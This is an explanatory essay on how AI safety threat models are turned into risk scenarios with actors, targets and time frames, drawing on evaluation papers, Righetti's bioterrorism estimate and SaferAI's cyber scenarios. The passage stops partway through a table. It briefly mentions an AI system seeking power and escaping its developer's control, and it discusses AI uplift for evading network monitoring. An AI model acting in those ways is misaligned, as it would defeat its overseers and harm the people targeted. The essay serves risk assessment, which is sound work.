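# How AI threat models become risk scenarios with actors, targets and time frames

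## What a risk scenario adds to a threat model

In AI safety, a threat model is a category of danger that an AI system's capabilities could create, such as help with building a biological weapon. A risk scenario adds details about who carries out the harmful act, what kind of victim is harmed, how the attack happens, and over what period. AI developers and the governments that oversee them use both when deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release. "Could this model help with a cyberattack?" is too broad a question for that decision. The answer is yes whether the model helps a teenager deface a website or a spy agency shut down a power station, but the two cases call for different treatment.

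In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself as common threat models among the large developers. Zhang also criticizes pre-release risk work for routinely leaving the attacker implicit or specifying it inconsistently. Results are then hard to compare, because two teams may both report that a model "gives little help with bioweapons" when one had a lone student in mind and the other a state laboratory.

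### Hazard, threat and risk

A hazard, or source of danger, is different from a risk. Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but a small one to a passenger on a liner. A threat is narrower than a hazard. Open Risk Manual's *Threat Model versus Risk Model* reserves the word for a risk factor that involves an agent's malicious intent, which would include a burglar but not the ocean.

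A risk analysis, on Kaplan and Garrick's account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario $s_i$ gets a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole list of these triplets:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

In a footnote they define a hazard as the same list without its probabilities, $\{(s_i, x_i)\}$, and this definition fits AI rather well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, so a score on a capability test is only an input to a risk estimate. A developer could know everything a model can do and still not know the probability $p_i$, because it also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whom they target,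 and how well those victims defend themselves.

Many writers reduce the triplets to one number by multiplying probability and damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page in an engineering textbook, gives this product as an often-used definition of risk and the triplets as the more general one. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continual monitoring of AI systems, likewise defines AI risk as an expected magnitude of harm. Kaplan and Garrick found the product misleading. In an invented example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion dollars' damage and a certain loss of one million dollars both give a product of one million dollars, yet a government would prepare for them quite differently. Listing each scenario with its own probability and damage preserves that difference.

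A probability also needs a period or some other unit of exposure. Engineers usually work per year, which is why the TU Delft page expresses risk in euros per year. In a 2025 Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell gives the simplest definition of risk as the probability that a system fails in a given time frame. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows why the period matters. The probability that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm may be tiny, but the probability that at least one interaction with the same system causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over users and time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of harm is one in a million per conversation and that people hold a million independent conversations a year. The chance of at least one harmful conversation in the year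 is then about 63 per cent. The unit can also be something other than time. Kaplan and Garrick print a table of radiation exposures in which every probability is for a single 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel.

### What the scenario adds

The distinction between a threat model and a risk scenario comes from work on designing safety tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written at the security firm Pattern Labs, describes threat modelling as working out which kinds of danger could follow once frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, have certain abilities. A risk scenario is "a particular manifestation of a threat model" that adds "external variables", such as classes of targets and precise time frames.

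External variables are facts about the world outside the AI system, such as whether a hospital keeps backup copies of its records, how many reactors a country has, or whether a criminal has two weeks or two years to carry out an attack. These facts don't change with the model's test scores, and no test of the model will reveal them. A developer can measure capabilities in its own laboratory, but for external variables it has to rely on incident reports, people who know the attackers and the victims, or assumptions.

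Gekker and colleagues give two threat models from cybersecurity:

- AI models might give uplift to security experts, that is, improve their chance, speed or scale of success, so that they could create state-of-the-art cyber weapons that only nation states could build before.
- Developers with no background in security might create automated attack tools, which could make high-end tools more widely available.

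Each threat model already has an actor of sorts. The paper lets analysts divide threat models by actor, target or other parameters, so the boundary between a threat model and a risk scenario is less sharp than the two definitions suggest. But an actor alone does not make a scenario, because a label such as "security experts" identifies a type of person without giving a motive, victim or date.

Their two example scenarios are more detailed. In one, a cybersecurity expert with support from an AI system develops malware on a par with Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. The expert decides to attack a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment. In the other, a talented developer uses language models to quickly create advanced ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and sells it to several cyber-criminals.

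The reactor scenario has an actor, a motive and a class of target, and the comparison with Stuxnet indicates how good the malware would have to be. But it has no time frame, and the probability that a resentful expert attacks depends on whether the period is the year after the model's release or the next thirty years. The ransomware scenario also lacks a time frame, since "quickly" describes the developer's pace of work and doesn't set a period over which attacks could be counted. It lacks a class of target too. The criminals who buy the program are further actors, and the harm starts only when they use it, which could be against a hospital or a chain of car washes.

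Both examples are therefore incomplete by the paper's definition. This is a minor fault in a list of definitions, and the longer worked example later in the paper does specify a period and a jurisdiction. But a reader who saw only the two short examples would think that a vivid sentence about an attacker is enough to make a scenario.

Under the definition, a risk scenario may also be "a narrow and well defined group of specific scenarios". Kaplan and Garrick had gone further and held that the entries in their list are categories. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. No analyst ever describes a single future event in full, so the analyst only chooses how wide the group should be. A scenario with the target class "regional hospitals" still covers thousands of possible attacks.

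*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines the actor in a scenario as whoever turns a hazard into a harmful event, the target as the entity that suffers the harm, and the vector as the type of attack, such as a deceptive email or a malicious software update. Two additions are useful for AI. The actor can be an AI system as well as a person, a group or a state, and the description of a target class should include how well its members defend themselves, because a bank is harder to rob than a corner shop. The time frame is the period over which an analyst counts the harm, or over which the scenario's assumptions are meant to hold. It differs from the "time horizon" that Zhang lists among six attributes of an attacker. For example, a spy agency can have a ten-year horizon in a scenario that covers only one year.

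### The same words elsewhere

These terms have other meanings in neighbouring fields. *A FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Goyal, Scott and Tucker, 2025) gives those used by the FAIR Institute, which promotes a method of expressing cyber risk in money. On the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the dangers of advanced AI, *Threat Models (AI)* by Dougherty and Pfau uses "threat model" for what others would call a scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the word "threat".

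| Source | Term | Meaning | Actor | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekker and colleagues | Risk scenario | A particular manifestation of a threat model, with external variables | In both examples | In the definition, in neither short example |
| Kaplan and Garrick | Scenario | An answer to "what can happen?", alongside a likelihood and a consequence | Optional | Only through the likelihood |
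| Goyal and colleagues | Cyber risk scenario | A time-bound, probable loss event | Required | In the definition, absent from the template |
| Dougherty and Pfau | Threat model | A story of how a particular risk plays out | Often the AI itself | Optional |
| Chin | Risk pathway model | The steps from a source of risk to a harm | Optional | Optional |

In the FAIR guide, the most practical of these, Goyal and colleagues rewrite the vague entries that fill corporate risk registers. For example, "We might get hit by ransomware" becomes a scenario in which a ransomware gang encrypts a company's billing and payment processing, and the effects are downtime and a ransom demand. Their template has slots for a threat, an asset, a method (or vector) and an effect. It has no slot for time, although their definition lists "time-bound" first, and none of the rewritten entries includes a time frame.

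Tony Martin-Vegue's 2021 article for ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern computer systems, has the same omission. His full written scenario includes "when or how often the event might occur", but his one-sentence version for boards and risk registers leaves it out. Perhaps this does little damage there, because companies tend to estimate losses by the year and a reader can fill in the missing period. His own example is a data-centre outage that costs an average of 40 million dollars a year. But a reader can't safely assume a one-year period for an AI model whose effects may build up over several years.

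A company also knows that it would be the victim, so it only has to choose which of its assets to worry about. The developer of an AI model can't assume a particular victim, because its users could attack almost anyone.

Writers on the Alignment Forum emphasise how the dangerous system comes to exist. Dougherty and Pfau take their fuller definition from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah defines a threat model as a development model, which explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, combined with a risk model, which explains how that system leads to existential catastrophe. The old picture of an AI that single-mindedly maximises some quantity has a risk model, in which the system seeks power, resources and its own survival, but it doesn't explain how anyone would build the system, so he cannot say how likely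 it is. For systems that grow out of language models, he has a plausible route to powerful AI but no account of the harm, so he cannot say what would prevent it. In his own candidate, which has both parts, neural networks trained on many tasks develop general skills. The world then changes, in a pandemic for instance, and the system adapts and stays influential but no longer does what people want.

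That is a causal story, not just a category of danger, but it has no particular target class or period, so it is not yet a risk scenario in Gekker and colleagues' terms. Most of its detail is about the AI system, whereas a security analyst would focus on the attacker and the victim.

Chin objects to the term "threat modelling" because it implies that somebody is out to cause harm, and some AI risks have no clear actor of that kind. He notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses "risk modelling", and he calls his own method "risk pathway modelling". Touzet and colleagues similarly treat threat modelling as the part of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary. The objection is weaker if an AI system can count as the actor, because threat modelling then covers a system that escapes its developer's control. It still applies to environmental risk,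 one of the six catastrophic risks that Chin maps, where it is hard to identify an attacker of any kind. Scenarios for such risks have to omit the actor and rely on the target class and time frame.

### One threat model, three scenarios

The effect of the external variables is easiest to see when only one changes at a time. The three scenarios below are based on the threat model in which people without security training create attack tools with AI's help. The scenarios and the numbers after them are invented.

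- Dental clinics, one year: a web developer with no security training uses an AI system to write ransomware, sends it out by email, and locks the patient records of small dental clinics within twelve months of the model's release.
- Electricity companies, one year: the same developer, with the same AI system and the same kind of email, locks the control-room computers of regional electricity companies within twelve months of the release.
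- Electricity companies, five years: the same developer does the same thing to the same kind of company within five years of the release.

Changing only the target class, from clinics to electricity companies, changes both the AI capability that matters most and the damage an attack could do. A small clinic is unlikely to employ anyone to watch its network, so ordinary ransomware may be enough. An electricity company probably monitors its systems, so the malware would have to escape detection and then spread from an office computer to the control room. The critical capability, meaning the ability of the AI system that would make the decisive difference, is therefore writing ransomware that works in the clinic scenario, and hiding and moving inside a guarded network in the electricity scenario. If a developer's tests show that its model can write the ransomware but cannot hide it from monitoring,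 the model adds to the risk for clinics but adds very little for electricity companies. The damage differs too, with cancelled appointments at the clinics and a possible blackout if an electricity company is attacked.

Lengthening a scenario's period from one year to five raises the chance of an attack, even if the attacker, the victims and the model stay the same. If the chance of a successful attack on an electricity company is 2 per cent in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance over five years is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 9.6 per cent. A decision maker who refuses any model with more than a 5 per cent chance of such an attack would release this model under the one-year scenario but block it under the five-year scenario. Stating both the chance and the limit per year removes the contradiction if the yearly chance stays constant, but it may well change as companies repair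 their defences and better AI models arrive.

There are three main views on how scenarios should inform a decision such as whether to release a model. The first is to choose a few narrow scenarios to suit the decision. Gekker and colleagues do this by starting with the person who has to decide and setting aside whatever cannot bear on that person's question. The second view, held by Murray and colleagues, is that a go/no-go decision needs a scenario set, a list of scenarios that together represent a sufficiently large part of the risk. The third is to base the decision on capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will act, and to use scenarios only to help choose those levels. Gekker and colleagues partly share this view, because they would rely mainly on capability thresholds and less on risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability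 and severity of the harm itself.

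## The case for letting the decision choose the scenario

A threat model such as "AI helps people attack critical infrastructure" contains more scenarios than anyone could test, because power grids, waterworks, railways and hospitals all have their own computers and possible attackers. On the first of the three views, a scenario is worth analysing only if something the analysts might learn about it could change the decision maker's choice. If a government is deciding whether to allow a new AI model in a country without nuclear power stations, even an excellent study of attacks on nuclear power stations will not affect its choice.

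The idea is older than AI safety. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a report on how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses risk, the National Academies recommended settling which questions the agency's managers face, and which options they have, before assessing the risk. The Academies expected this planning to make an assessment more relevant to the problem and so more likely to influence what the managers do.

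Safety tests that were not designed for a particular decision can overstate or understate a model's danger. Gekker and colleagues point out that several research groups have measured cyber ability with problems from CSAW, a public hacking competition, although some of the problems, such as finding a path through a maze, have little to do with security. A high score could therefore lead a regulator to restrict a harmless model. Other researchers, for safety reasons, cut the model off from the internet during tests, which a real attacker would not do. A low score under those conditions could lead the regulator to release a dangerous model.

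Even a sound test's score can't be interpreted without a scenario. Cybench, a collection of security tasks, has one score for finishing whole tasks and another for finishing parts of them. Gekker and colleagues consider the whole-task score better for assessing an AI system that attacks by itself, and the partial score better for assessing one that helps a human attacker. A model that gets most of the way through every task but finishes none would look harmless on the whole-task score and rather useful to a criminal on the partial score.

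### From a decision to a test in four steps

Gekker and colleagues describe a four-step procedure and illustrate every step with the same example. In it, a decision maker worries that AI could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure, and has to decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed.

The procedure starts with who will use the test results and for what, including whether the results will be the only basis for the decision and whether experts will interpret them or an automatic system will issue a verdict. In the example, experts study the results and then decide whether to allow deployment. The decision maker cares only about the coming year and its own jurisdiction, such as the state in which it operates. These two limits rule out many scenarios, such as an attack that nobody could attempt for another three years or an attack on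 a foreign power grid, before anyone has discussed who the attackers are.

The threat models and scenarios come next. Gekker and colleagues ask which sectors matter, whether the developers know the infrastructure they would attack, and whether the worry is about insiders or anyone who can write software. If the state has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario. The decision maker in the example includes every kind of critical infrastructure the state has, but worries only about insiders, meaning software developers who work for the infrastructure companies, which excludes criminal gangs, foreign intelligence services and hobbyists.

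The nuclear scenario drops out because the state has no nuclear plant, which anyone can check. The outsider scenarios drop out because the decision maker isn't interested in them, and the paper doesn't explain why. There may be a good reason, since the paper allows a test to be part of a larger collection, and another part could cover outsiders. But a model on general release is available to a ransomware gang as well as to an electricity company's own programmers, so a decision to release it affects the danger from both.

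The third step is to work out which capabilities would make a critical difference to the attacker. Most attacks require several abilities, and testing all of them would waste effort. Gekker and colleagues look for three kinds:

- abilities that remove a bottleneck for the attacker
- abilities that deal with the hardest part of the work
- abilities that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale

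Choosing an insider also shortens this list. A software developer at a power company can already program and knows something about the company's systems, so an AI system that offers general programming help or basic facts about power grids adds little. The insider also does not need help with outside reconnaissance, such as searching public sources for information about the company, because they probably work from within its network. Gekker and colleagues keep lateral movement on the list, which means getting from one computer to other, more important computers on the same network while still being able to run malicious code. A programmer with a login for the billing system, for example, would need this ability to reach the machines that control the current. If the attacker were an outsider, reconnaissance and the first break-in would have to go back on the list.

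Finally, someone has to set the capability threshold, which can be a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found from a known list, or a description such as "high-school level". They can work back from a level of risk that the decision maker would not accept, or ask whether the AI system surpasses what attackers can already do. The threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, and there should be a reason to think that crossing it makes the harm more likely. Experts should also be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Gekker and colleagues consider this agreement crucial, and they want arguments about the threshold to take place while the test is being designed, before there is a score. The need for agreement is also why they prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds, as do Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

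In the example, malicious code that most basic security products would catch is unlikely to do damage, because infrastructure companies monitor their networks. A possible threshold is therefore code that spreads from inside the network and very probably escapes detection. Gekker and colleagues suggest a working figure of 10 per cent, so the AI system crosses the threshold if it can write code that spreads this way and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10 per cent of the time. The testers could run the code against security products that meet the state's required standard and that companies use now or will install within the year. The limits from the first step, one jurisdiction and one year, determine which security software the testers have to buy.

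The 10 per cent is a working assumption with no calculation behind it, and the risk it implies depends on the scenario. Suppose an insider can try ten times without anyone noticing the failures. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. If every failure sets off an alarm, the insider may get only one attempt. A decision maker would want a much lower threshold in the first case than in the second, and the test score can't show which case applies. The figure also doesn't account for how many insiders want to attack their employer.

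### From a test result to an estimate of deaths

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is still little guidance on how to use test results in a broader estimate of risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempts this for one narrow scenario. The paper estimates how many more deaths to expect if a trial finds that an AI system raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

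His report for the research organisation GovAI is meant to help people decide whether a developer should add safeguards before selling such a system. He doesn't make that decision or name the person who has to, so his scenario is less closely tied to a decision than the infrastructure example, but it is just as narrow. The actor is a "lone wolf", defined as one person or a group of up to five who intend harm and act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The harm is an epidemic, defined as a contagious outbreak that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

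Righetti chose epidemics because they could kill far more people than most other biological attacks. He chose lone wolves because they are among the attackers least likely to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. He excludes state weapons programmes, larger groups and biological agents that do not spread from person to person, so his result is closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from such an AI system than to an estimate of the total.

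He multiplies six quantities to get deaths per year:

$$\text{deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

$A$ is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try. $L$ is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and $O$ is the share of those who could also carry out the plan in the real world while avoiding the police. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year. $E$ is the probability that a release grows into an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates $A$, $L$, $O$ and $R$ separately for three groups of people. An arrow in the table marks a value that changes when the AI system crosses his thresholds.

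| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| $L$, laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| $O$, operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| $R$, would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| $E$, becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $D$, deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

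(Righetti's own tables label $O$ as the share of attackers who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but his definition makes it a success rate. His executive summary also has 33 per cent where the detailed tables have 26.)

Without help from AI, 20 per cent of the 150,000 PhDs could make the virus and 67 per cent of those could carry out the plan, which leaves about 20,000 people. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, there are 0.006 attempts a year, and a fifth of those become epidemics. Adding the results for the other two groups gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16 per cent. Righetti's simulations, which draw each input from a range of values, give 0.15 per cent. With the AI system, the same calculation gives about 1.1 per cent and the simulations 1.0 per cent.

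The calculation also shows who the extra attackers would be. Before AI, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, even though they are by far the smallest group. With AI, people with STEM bachelor's degrees account for about 60 per cent, because there are so many of them and a tenth can now do the laboratory work.

Only about a third of the increase comes directly from the trial result. Changing only the bachelors' laboratory success in the table, from 1 to 11 per cent, raises the yearly chance from 0.16 to about 0.47 per cent. The rest comes from assumptions about things the trial did not measure. Righetti assumes that the same AI system would double the PhDs' success and raise everyone else's tenfold. He also assumes that twice as many people in the two less qualified groups would try, because word might spread that it had become easier.

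Righetti's scenario also requires a second test result, showing that the AI system helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. $O$ still stays the same in the table because he assumes that better planning roughly cancels out the lower natural ability of the newcomers, who would not have got through the laboratory stage without AI.

Estimated deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At about 8.75 million dollars per life, a figure from US government practice, the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to roughly 100 billion dollars a year. Righetti calls the 2,000 and 14,000 "expected" deaths, but multiplying out the table gives about 4,000 and 28,000. Elsewhere he describes the 2,000 as the median of his simulations. That probably explains the gap, because a few simulated epidemics with enormous death tolls raise the average well above the median. A decision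 maker weighing costs against benefits normally needs the average, so should probably use a higher figure than the one in the report's summary.

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90 per cent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before AI and 0.15 to 13 per cent after it. For deaths per year, the range after AI is 1,200 to 305,000. Many of the same unknowns, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, push the before and after estimates up or down together, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

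Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimate was an increase from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. The reviewers had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which he acknowledges could have anchored them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. The individual answers also differed widely, and in some cases one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on a discussion among experts in AI and biology, also says that credible baselines for this kind of risk are hard to set.

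The narrow scenario therefore shows where experts disagree, even though it does not produce a precise answer. Those who think the danger is exaggerated can say whether they doubt the laboratory figures, the number of willing attackers or the chance that an epidemic takes off, and they can enter their own values in an online version of the model. Righetti found the evidence strongest on how many people have the relevant education and how severe epidemics are, and weakest on how many people would want to start one and whether the virus would spread. Nobody could have sorted the evidence this way for "AI and biological weapons" in general, because a scenario about a state laboratory would need quite different inputs. Despite the wide ranges, he concludes that targeted safeguards are justified if AI systems cross these thresholds, but that the benefits of AI for science and medicine count against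 more sweeping measures.

### An argument for release

A developer can also use chosen scenarios to argue that a model is safe enough to release. This is called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show what a safety case for cyberattack risk might look like. They use an "inability" argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not provide dangerous help even without any safeguards.

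They begin with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into combinations of actor, vector and target. In their main example, the model helps someone with technical skills but no security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next type of attacker up. The evidence comes from exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. To interpret a score, the testers also need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search.

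Goemans and colleagues want developers to test at least the "easiest" combinations, those that depend on the least sophisticated abilities, but the template doesn't require testing every one. They reason that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to be of much concern in a harder one. This saves even more work than Gekker and colleagues' procedure, because a scenario can be relevant to the decision and still not need its own test.

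The saving depends on tasks having a single order of difficulty and every attacker starting with the easiest. The insider at the power company shows why that may be wrong. The insider can already program and has access to the network, and lacks only the ability to move through it undetected (lateral movement). A model could be poor at helping a beginner find a weakness in unfamiliar software but good at lateral movement. It would then appear safe on the easy test even though it could supply the one skill the insider lacks. Goemans and colleagues partly address this by requiring developers to justify which combinations they chose, preferably with outside experts. A developer with insiders on its list would then have to test for them separately.

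An inability argument also stops working once the model passes the tests. The developer must then argue that its safeguards hold, or that the model reliably behaves well even though it could do harm.

The combinations in the template have no time frame. Goemans and colleagues instead rely on revising the safety case when circumstances change. They separate conventional attacks, which a developer can list and test for before release, from new kinds that nobody has foreseen. For the new kinds, the developer has to monitor how people use the model, update the argument if new dangers appear, and have a plan for taking the model offline quickly. They admit that harm could occur faster than the monitors notice it, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product that is making money. A model that anyone can download and copy cannot be taken offline, so they suggest that its safety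 case may need more foresight and a wider range of scenarios from the start.

### What a chosen scope can leave out

A decision maker who wants to release a model could leave out the scenarios that the model would fail. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which commercial pressure leads evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. The insiders-only assumption in the infrastructure example would suit a developer whose model was very good at reconnaissance.

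An agency can produce a skewed result in good faith if its officials are preoccupied with one kind of disaster. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reports that 12 of the 15 National Planning Scenarios of FEMA, the US disaster agency, concerned terrorism. Planners used the scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed, and the resulting list favoured terrorist threats at the expense of others.

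The choice of scope can reverse a comparison. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) scores different types of software team against a list of failure scenarios, leaving out any that a team's systems could not suffer. For example, it doesn't score a team on runaway agents if the team's software contains no autonomous AI agents. When it scored every team on every scenario, the comparison reversed, and conventional software teams had the most low marks. The paper reasonably argues for the narrower scope on the grounds that a team shouldn't lose marks for failing to manage a danger it doesn't have, but it also publishes the result of the wider scoring. A developer that tests only for insiders could likewise report how its conclusion would change if it counted outsiders too.

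Defenders of the decision-first view can reply that their method makes a convenient scope easier to spot. Under the procedure of Gekker and colleagues, a team writes down its scope ("insiders only, one state, one year") and its threshold before anyone runs a test, so critics can object to the scope before anyone knows what answer it will produce. If a team never writes its scope down, critics have to guess it. The scope can also change. Gekker and colleagues expect threat models to change as the tests develop, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that lasts from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

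I think this reply works when the concern is that someone will quietly adjust the scope after seeing the scores. It works less well when the scope is openly stated but too narrow, unless someone outside the company can read it and insist on changes.

Revision also reopens the loophole if a developer can drop a scenario after the model fails it. A sensible rule would let anyone add scenarios at any time but require outside approval to remove one after testing begins.

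Harm that crosses a border is a harder problem for the infrastructure example. The decision maker drops the nuclear scenario because the state has no nuclear plants, but a neighbouring state may have one close to the border. If the AI system is available in both countries, an employee of the foreign plant could use it, and people on either side of the border might have to leave their homes. Righetti's scenario would make even less sense within one jurisdiction, because he counts potential attackers worldwide and an epidemic that starts abroad can still kill people at home.

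The decision-first view can accommodate this if scope depends on who would be harmed, wherever the target is. A state without nuclear plants would then keep a scenario about its neighbour's reactor and drop one about a reactor on another continent. Scope also depends on who is deciding. A regulator may have legal authority over only one country, but a developer that sells its model worldwide has no similar reason to exclude other countries, so the nuclear scenario was always in its scope.

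It isn't known whether the four steps lead to better decisions. Gekker and colleagues present their paper as a practitioners' perspective, drawn from their own work on evaluations, and leave experimental validation to future research. The infrastructure example uses assumed answers at every step, so it shows only that the procedure can be followed from start to finish. It doesn't show that the procedure would help a decision maker release fewer dangerous models, or block fewer harmless ones, than a longer and less selective list would.

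Keeping only the scenarios that could change the decision can also leave out risks that matter in combination. Suppose a government will block any model with more than a 5 per cent yearly chance of causing a major attack, and analysts find eight unrelated scenarios with a chance of 1 per cent each. None of the eight could change the decision by itself, so an analyst who checks them one at a time might drop them all. Together they give a chance of $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 7.7 per cent, so the government should block the model. Goemans and colleagues recognise this problem, and their template requires a full safety case to show that risks acceptable separately are also acceptable in total. However, analysts cannot include scenarios in that total if they have already dropped them. Touzet and colleagues make a related criticism of published AI risk scenarios, including Righetti's. They consider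 these scenarios helpful but not comprehensive, because each tends to cover a single domain, and add that safety cases are no substitute for building scenarios comprehensively. Murray and colleagues propose a set of scenarios meant to cover more of the risk.

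## The case for modelling a representative set of scenarios

People can use one AI model for many kinds of attack, and the example of the eight small risks shows that a government could find the total risk unacceptable even if it would accept each one individually. This is the best reason to agree with Murray and colleagues, at the research group SaferAI, that a decision to release a model requires a representative set of scenarios.

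The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. SaferAI would like regulators to be able to set comparable limits on risk from AI, such as a maximum expected damage in dollars per year. Regulators could not compare a test score with such a limit, and the damage from a single scenario would understate the total.

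Starting from a broad list also makes convenient omissions easier to spot. If analysts list every combination of attacker and victim before crossing some out, a critic can see which ones they removed and ask why. In the infrastructure example, to assume that all attackers were insiders, the analysts would have had to cross criminal gangs and foreign intelligence services off the list.

Putting numbers on the scenarios makes them easier to prove wrong. If analysts predict that AI will multiply ransomware losses by ten and the losses stay flat, they have to re-examine their model. They could defend a forecast of "significantly" more ransomware after almost any outcome.

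### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

SaferAI's method has six steps. Analysts choose the scenarios, break each one into parts they can estimate, and estimate the baseline risk, which assumes little or no use of AI. They then pick test results as evidence of what an AI system can do, estimate the uplift at different levels of ability, and combine the estimates into a range of yearly damage for each scenario.

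To choose cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues start from existing lists of actors, targets and attack vectors. The actors come from a scale by the think tank RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). The targets come from official American and British lists of critical infrastructure, and the vectors from a Google DeepMind study of real attacks. Combining the five actor levels, the 16 sectors on the American list and the seven vectors gives 560 possible scenarios.

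The DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI or tried to. Rodriguez and colleagues used these incidents to identify representative attack chains, the sequences of steps from choosing a victim to doing the damage. They then asked experts to find the bottlenecks, steps that take at least 10 per cent of the attack's total estimated resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need.

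Suppose an attack costs 100,000 dollars, including 40,000 to find an unknown flaw in the victim's software and 5,000 to write a deceptive email. An AI system that halves the cost of finding the flaw saves the attacker 20,000 dollars. A system that writes the email for free saves only 5,000, so under the 10 per cent rule a tester can ignore that step. But a cheap step can still be the one that usually fails. If the email fools its reader only one time in fifty, a system that writes more convincing emails could help the attacker more than one that finds flaws cheaply.

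SaferAI estimates probabilities instead of costs, mainly because probabilities suit more kinds of risk and don't require converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. Murray and colleagues concede that cost may be a simpler way to express uplift.

They reduce the 560 combinations by looking at history and plausibility. They favour attacks that have been common, and they drop unrealistic pairings, such as an amateur against a well-guarded defence target. They then look for scenarios that show the different ways in which AI could help:

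- capability, where AI improves the quality of an attack
- throughput, where it lets attackers do more, or do it faster
- novelty, where it makes possible an attack that wasn't possible before

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), also removes near-duplicates and scenarios in which AI would give negligible help. The researchers worked through several drafts of the list with four security experts. The researchers had to add to DeepMind's vectors, because a category such as phishing describes only one step of an attack. The final list has nine scenarios, each measured by the economic damage it causes worldwide in a year.

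| Scenario | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lone amateur with up to 1,000 dollars (OC1) | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a real invoice |
| 2 | One to three criminals with about 10,000 dollars (OC2) | Clinics, law firms, schools and similar holders of data | Buying stolen passwords, copying data and threatening to publish it |
| 3 | The same kind of small group (OC2) | Small and medium firms | Phishing to plant password-stealing software, then selling the passwords |
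| 4 | About ten professionals with up to 1 million dollars (OC3) | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails, sometimes for ransom |
| 5 | A ransomware group of about ten (OC3) | Firms with 75 to 250 employees | Breaking in through a web application, stealing files and locking them |
| 6 | A ransomware group of about ten (OC3) | Firms with revenue of 250 million to 1 billion dollars | The same attack for a larger ransom |
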